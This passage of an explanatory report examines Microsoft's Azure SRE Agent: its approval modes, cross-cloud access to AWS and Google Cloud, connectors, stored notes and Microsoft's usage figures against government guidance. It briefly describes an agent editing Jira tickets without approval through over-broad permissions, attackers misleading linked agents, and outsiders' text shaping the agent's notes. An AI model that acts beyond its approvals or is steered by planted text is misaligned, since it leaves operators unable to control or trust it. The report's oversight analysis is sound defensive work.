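Both sets of findings raise a problem with Microsoft's advice to run the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the types of repair that people always approve to Autonomous mode. People who approve without reading also approve every time, so a perfect record of approvals may show only that nobody was paying attention. The period is also too short for the furniture shop, which would see only two to four incidents in that time if it had fifty a year. The shop would do better to look at what happened after each approved repair, including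 whether the fault came back, and to wait until it had seen the same type of fault several times.

### Reaching AWS and Google Cloud

At first, Azure SRE Agent's own roles covered only Azure. In November 2026, Microsoft released previews of built-in connectors to AWS and Google Cloud, which it describes in posts collected under *azure sre agent*. In Microsoft's example, users start to see errors in a stock-keeping application that runs on Azure but reads its data from a database on AWS. The agent can check the application's logs in Azure and then the database's performance in AWS, which should show whether the problem is in Azure or AWS.

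To do this, the agent needs separate access to each cloud.

| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent signs in | Its managed identity | A trust link from an Azure managed identity to an AWS role | A trust link from an Azure managed identity to Google's identity system |
| What sets its permissions | Roles on resource groups | The role in each AWS account | Roles in each Google project |
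| Where to find a log of its actions | The company's Application Insights | CloudTrail | Cloud Audit Logs |

A trust link lets one cloud accept another's proof of identity, so nobody has to copy an AWS key into Azure, where it could leak or go out of date. The link establishes only the agent's identity, so an AWS administrator still has to decide what the agent can do in AWS. Its "Reader" role in Azure does not affect those permissions.

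Azure SRE Agent needs a separate connection for each AWS account, and each connection needs its own role. One Google connection can cover several projects, but only if the agent has the right roles in each. Google connections start with read access in Microsoft's settings. Changing this to write access doesn't add any rights in Google Cloud, so a company that wants the agent to make changes there has to update both the setting and the agent's Google Cloud roles.

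AWS connections share one set of tools and approval rules. If the shop lets the agent use a tool without approval in its AWS test account, the agent can also use it without approval in the production account. To treat the two accounts differently, the shop has to give the agent different permissions through the AWS roles. AWS customers can also use one of the labels that AWS introduced in March to write rules for requests that come through AWS's MCP server.

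An engineer might have to read three logs to find out what the agent did. In AWS, the agent's entries carry the same name for every investigation, so the engineer would have to match them to an incident by time. In Google Cloud, a company may have to switch on extra logging before the agent's reads appear.

AWS's own product, AWS DevOps Agent, needs much the same setup to reach Azure as Azure SRE Agent needs to reach AWS. AWS's *Connecting Azure Resources* explains how a customer registers the agent with Entra, Microsoft's identity system, sets up a trust link and gives the agent roles in Azure. A company that uses both clouds would therefore have to set up access in both, whichever supplier's agent it chose.

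The two agents can also work together. *Announcing AWS with Azure SRE Agent* (dbandaru, April 2026) describes an earlier connection that let Microsoft's agent reach more than 15,000 AWS operations and ask AWS DevOps Agent to investigate an incident. Handing investigations to AWS DevOps Agent could reduce the access Microsoft's agent needs in AWS. But if each agent trusts the other's reports, an attacker who misleads one may mislead both. The Australian Signals Directorate describes this risk for linked agents in general.

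### Connecting "any system"

In March, Microsoft (2026) wrote that customers could connect the agent to "any system" through MCP, and write their own tools in Python to call anything that accepts web requests. The agent isn't limited to a fixed list of systems, but the machine in the furniture shop's basement would still need a network route from Azure, software that accepts requests and an account for the agent. If the stock database has only one account, and that account can do anything, connecting the database gives the agent full control of it, whatever the agent's permission level in Azure.

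Some connections also need consent from outside the team that runs the agent. Microsoft's connector documentation gives the example of GitHub, where a member of the company's GitHub organisation has to agree.

The agent doesn't always use its separate identity in these other systems. One of Microsoft's November posts explains how to connect it to Jira, which companies use to track work, and to other Atlassian products. The post recommends using a personal token from an employee's Atlassian account, so the agent acts as that employee. It also provides a link that preselects every available permission, including those to create and change tickets and administer code repositories, though the agent has no tools for the repositories yet. Users can go back and choose fewer permissions, but someone in a hurry would probably keep them all. Even in review mode, the agent could change a ticket without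 approval.

Azure SRE Agent therefore covers a company's infrastructure most fully when all of it is on Azure. Outside Azure, the number of trust links, roles and logs grows with the number of systems, and a company with forty different systems might spend more time on these than on teaching the agent how the systems work.

### Learning how a site works

The agent also builds up knowledge of the systems it can reach by storing notes and looking them up later. According to Microsoft's overview, it can provide useful diagnosis on the first day. After a week it has knowledge of how the systems fit together and commonly fail, and after a month it can warn of future problems. Unlike Google, Microsoft doesn't describe retraining the model on each customer's records.

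After an investigation, the agent writes a summary of the symptoms, the cause and the fix that worked. It keeps these summaries permanently, along with files about the team's practices. It discards raw search results when the conversation ends, or earlier if it runs out of room in the prompt. A team can also upload its troubleshooting guides, and the agent can read the connected source code.

This could supply a lot of what the furniture shop's agent lacked. After one incident involving the scanners, the agent could have a note about them for the next one, though the two people who know the rule should ideally upload it before the first. The notes can also be wrong. If a restart cleared the stuck connections for an hour and the agent recorded the restart as the fix, it might restart checkout-v2 every time and never find the discount feature. Someone should read the notes now and then, particularly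 since outsiders' text may have influenced them.

Microsoft has published no test of how much these notes improve the agent's repairs. The "Week 1" and "Month 1" descriptions come from Microsoft, which sells the agent, and a company with one incident a week would presumably take longer to reach the level described for "Month 1".

### Microsoft's own figures

Microsoft announced in March that it had deployed more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services. It reported that they had saved engineers over 20,000 hours and mitigated more than 35,000 incidents, which is about 27 per agent. These are the largest figures available for a product of this kind, and they suggest that Microsoft trusts the agent with real work.

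Microsoft doesn't explain what counts as mitigating an incident. The agent may have fixed the problem itself or found the cause for an engineer to fix. The announcement also leaves out how many incidents the agents failed to resolve or made worse, how serious the incidents were, and how many agents had write access. A company deciding between Reader and Privileged would especially need the figure for write access.

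Even the time saved is unclear. The first version of *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*, posted under the name Mayunk_Jain (2026), gave the saving as 20,000 hours "every month". Microsoft later removed "every month", and the announcement no longer gives a period for the figure. Dividing 20,000 hours by 35,000 incidents gives about 34 minutes saved per incident, but the two numbers may not cover the same period.

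The announcement also mentions Ecolab, an early customer that cut its daily performance alerts from 30–40 to fewer than 10. The drop could mean that the agent helped Ecolab fix the underlying faults, or that somebody adjusted the alerts, which may be just as useful if most of them were false alarms.

### What official guidance recommends

Government advice is more cautious than Microsoft's product settings. The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published on May 1, 2026 advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that the agencies want people to keep approving high-impact actions.

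A strict reading of this advice would rule out letting Azure SRE Agent repair a live checkout in Autonomous mode. A company could still let it restart test systems, or investigate production with Reader access if the logs contain no customer data. The agencies' advice is probably too strict for an agent that restarts one service that starts again safely, since delay can also do harm. The advice is easier to defend for the database or monitoring settings, where a mistake could spread or go unnoticed. The product's design is compatible with much of the remaining advice. The agencies warn against keys that are permanent or shared by several agents, and a managed identity avoids both.

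The US has no finished standard for agents' identities yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is a draft proposal from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would build working examples from commercial products in a laboratory and turn them into a practical guide. It wouldn't create binding rules. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, was still due to present NIST's next steps in November.

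Microsoft's newest version of Azure SRE Agent, previewed in November, comes closer to what the agencies recommend. A developer can open it from the page of a single application. It uses the developer's identity rather than having its own, so it can see only what the developer can see. It asks for permission before it reads anything, can't change resources, and runs in an isolated environment that Azure deletes when the session ends. For the furniture shop, this would remove most of the risks of a permanent agent with its own roles, but someone would have to be awake to start it and would still have to restart checkout-v2 themselves.
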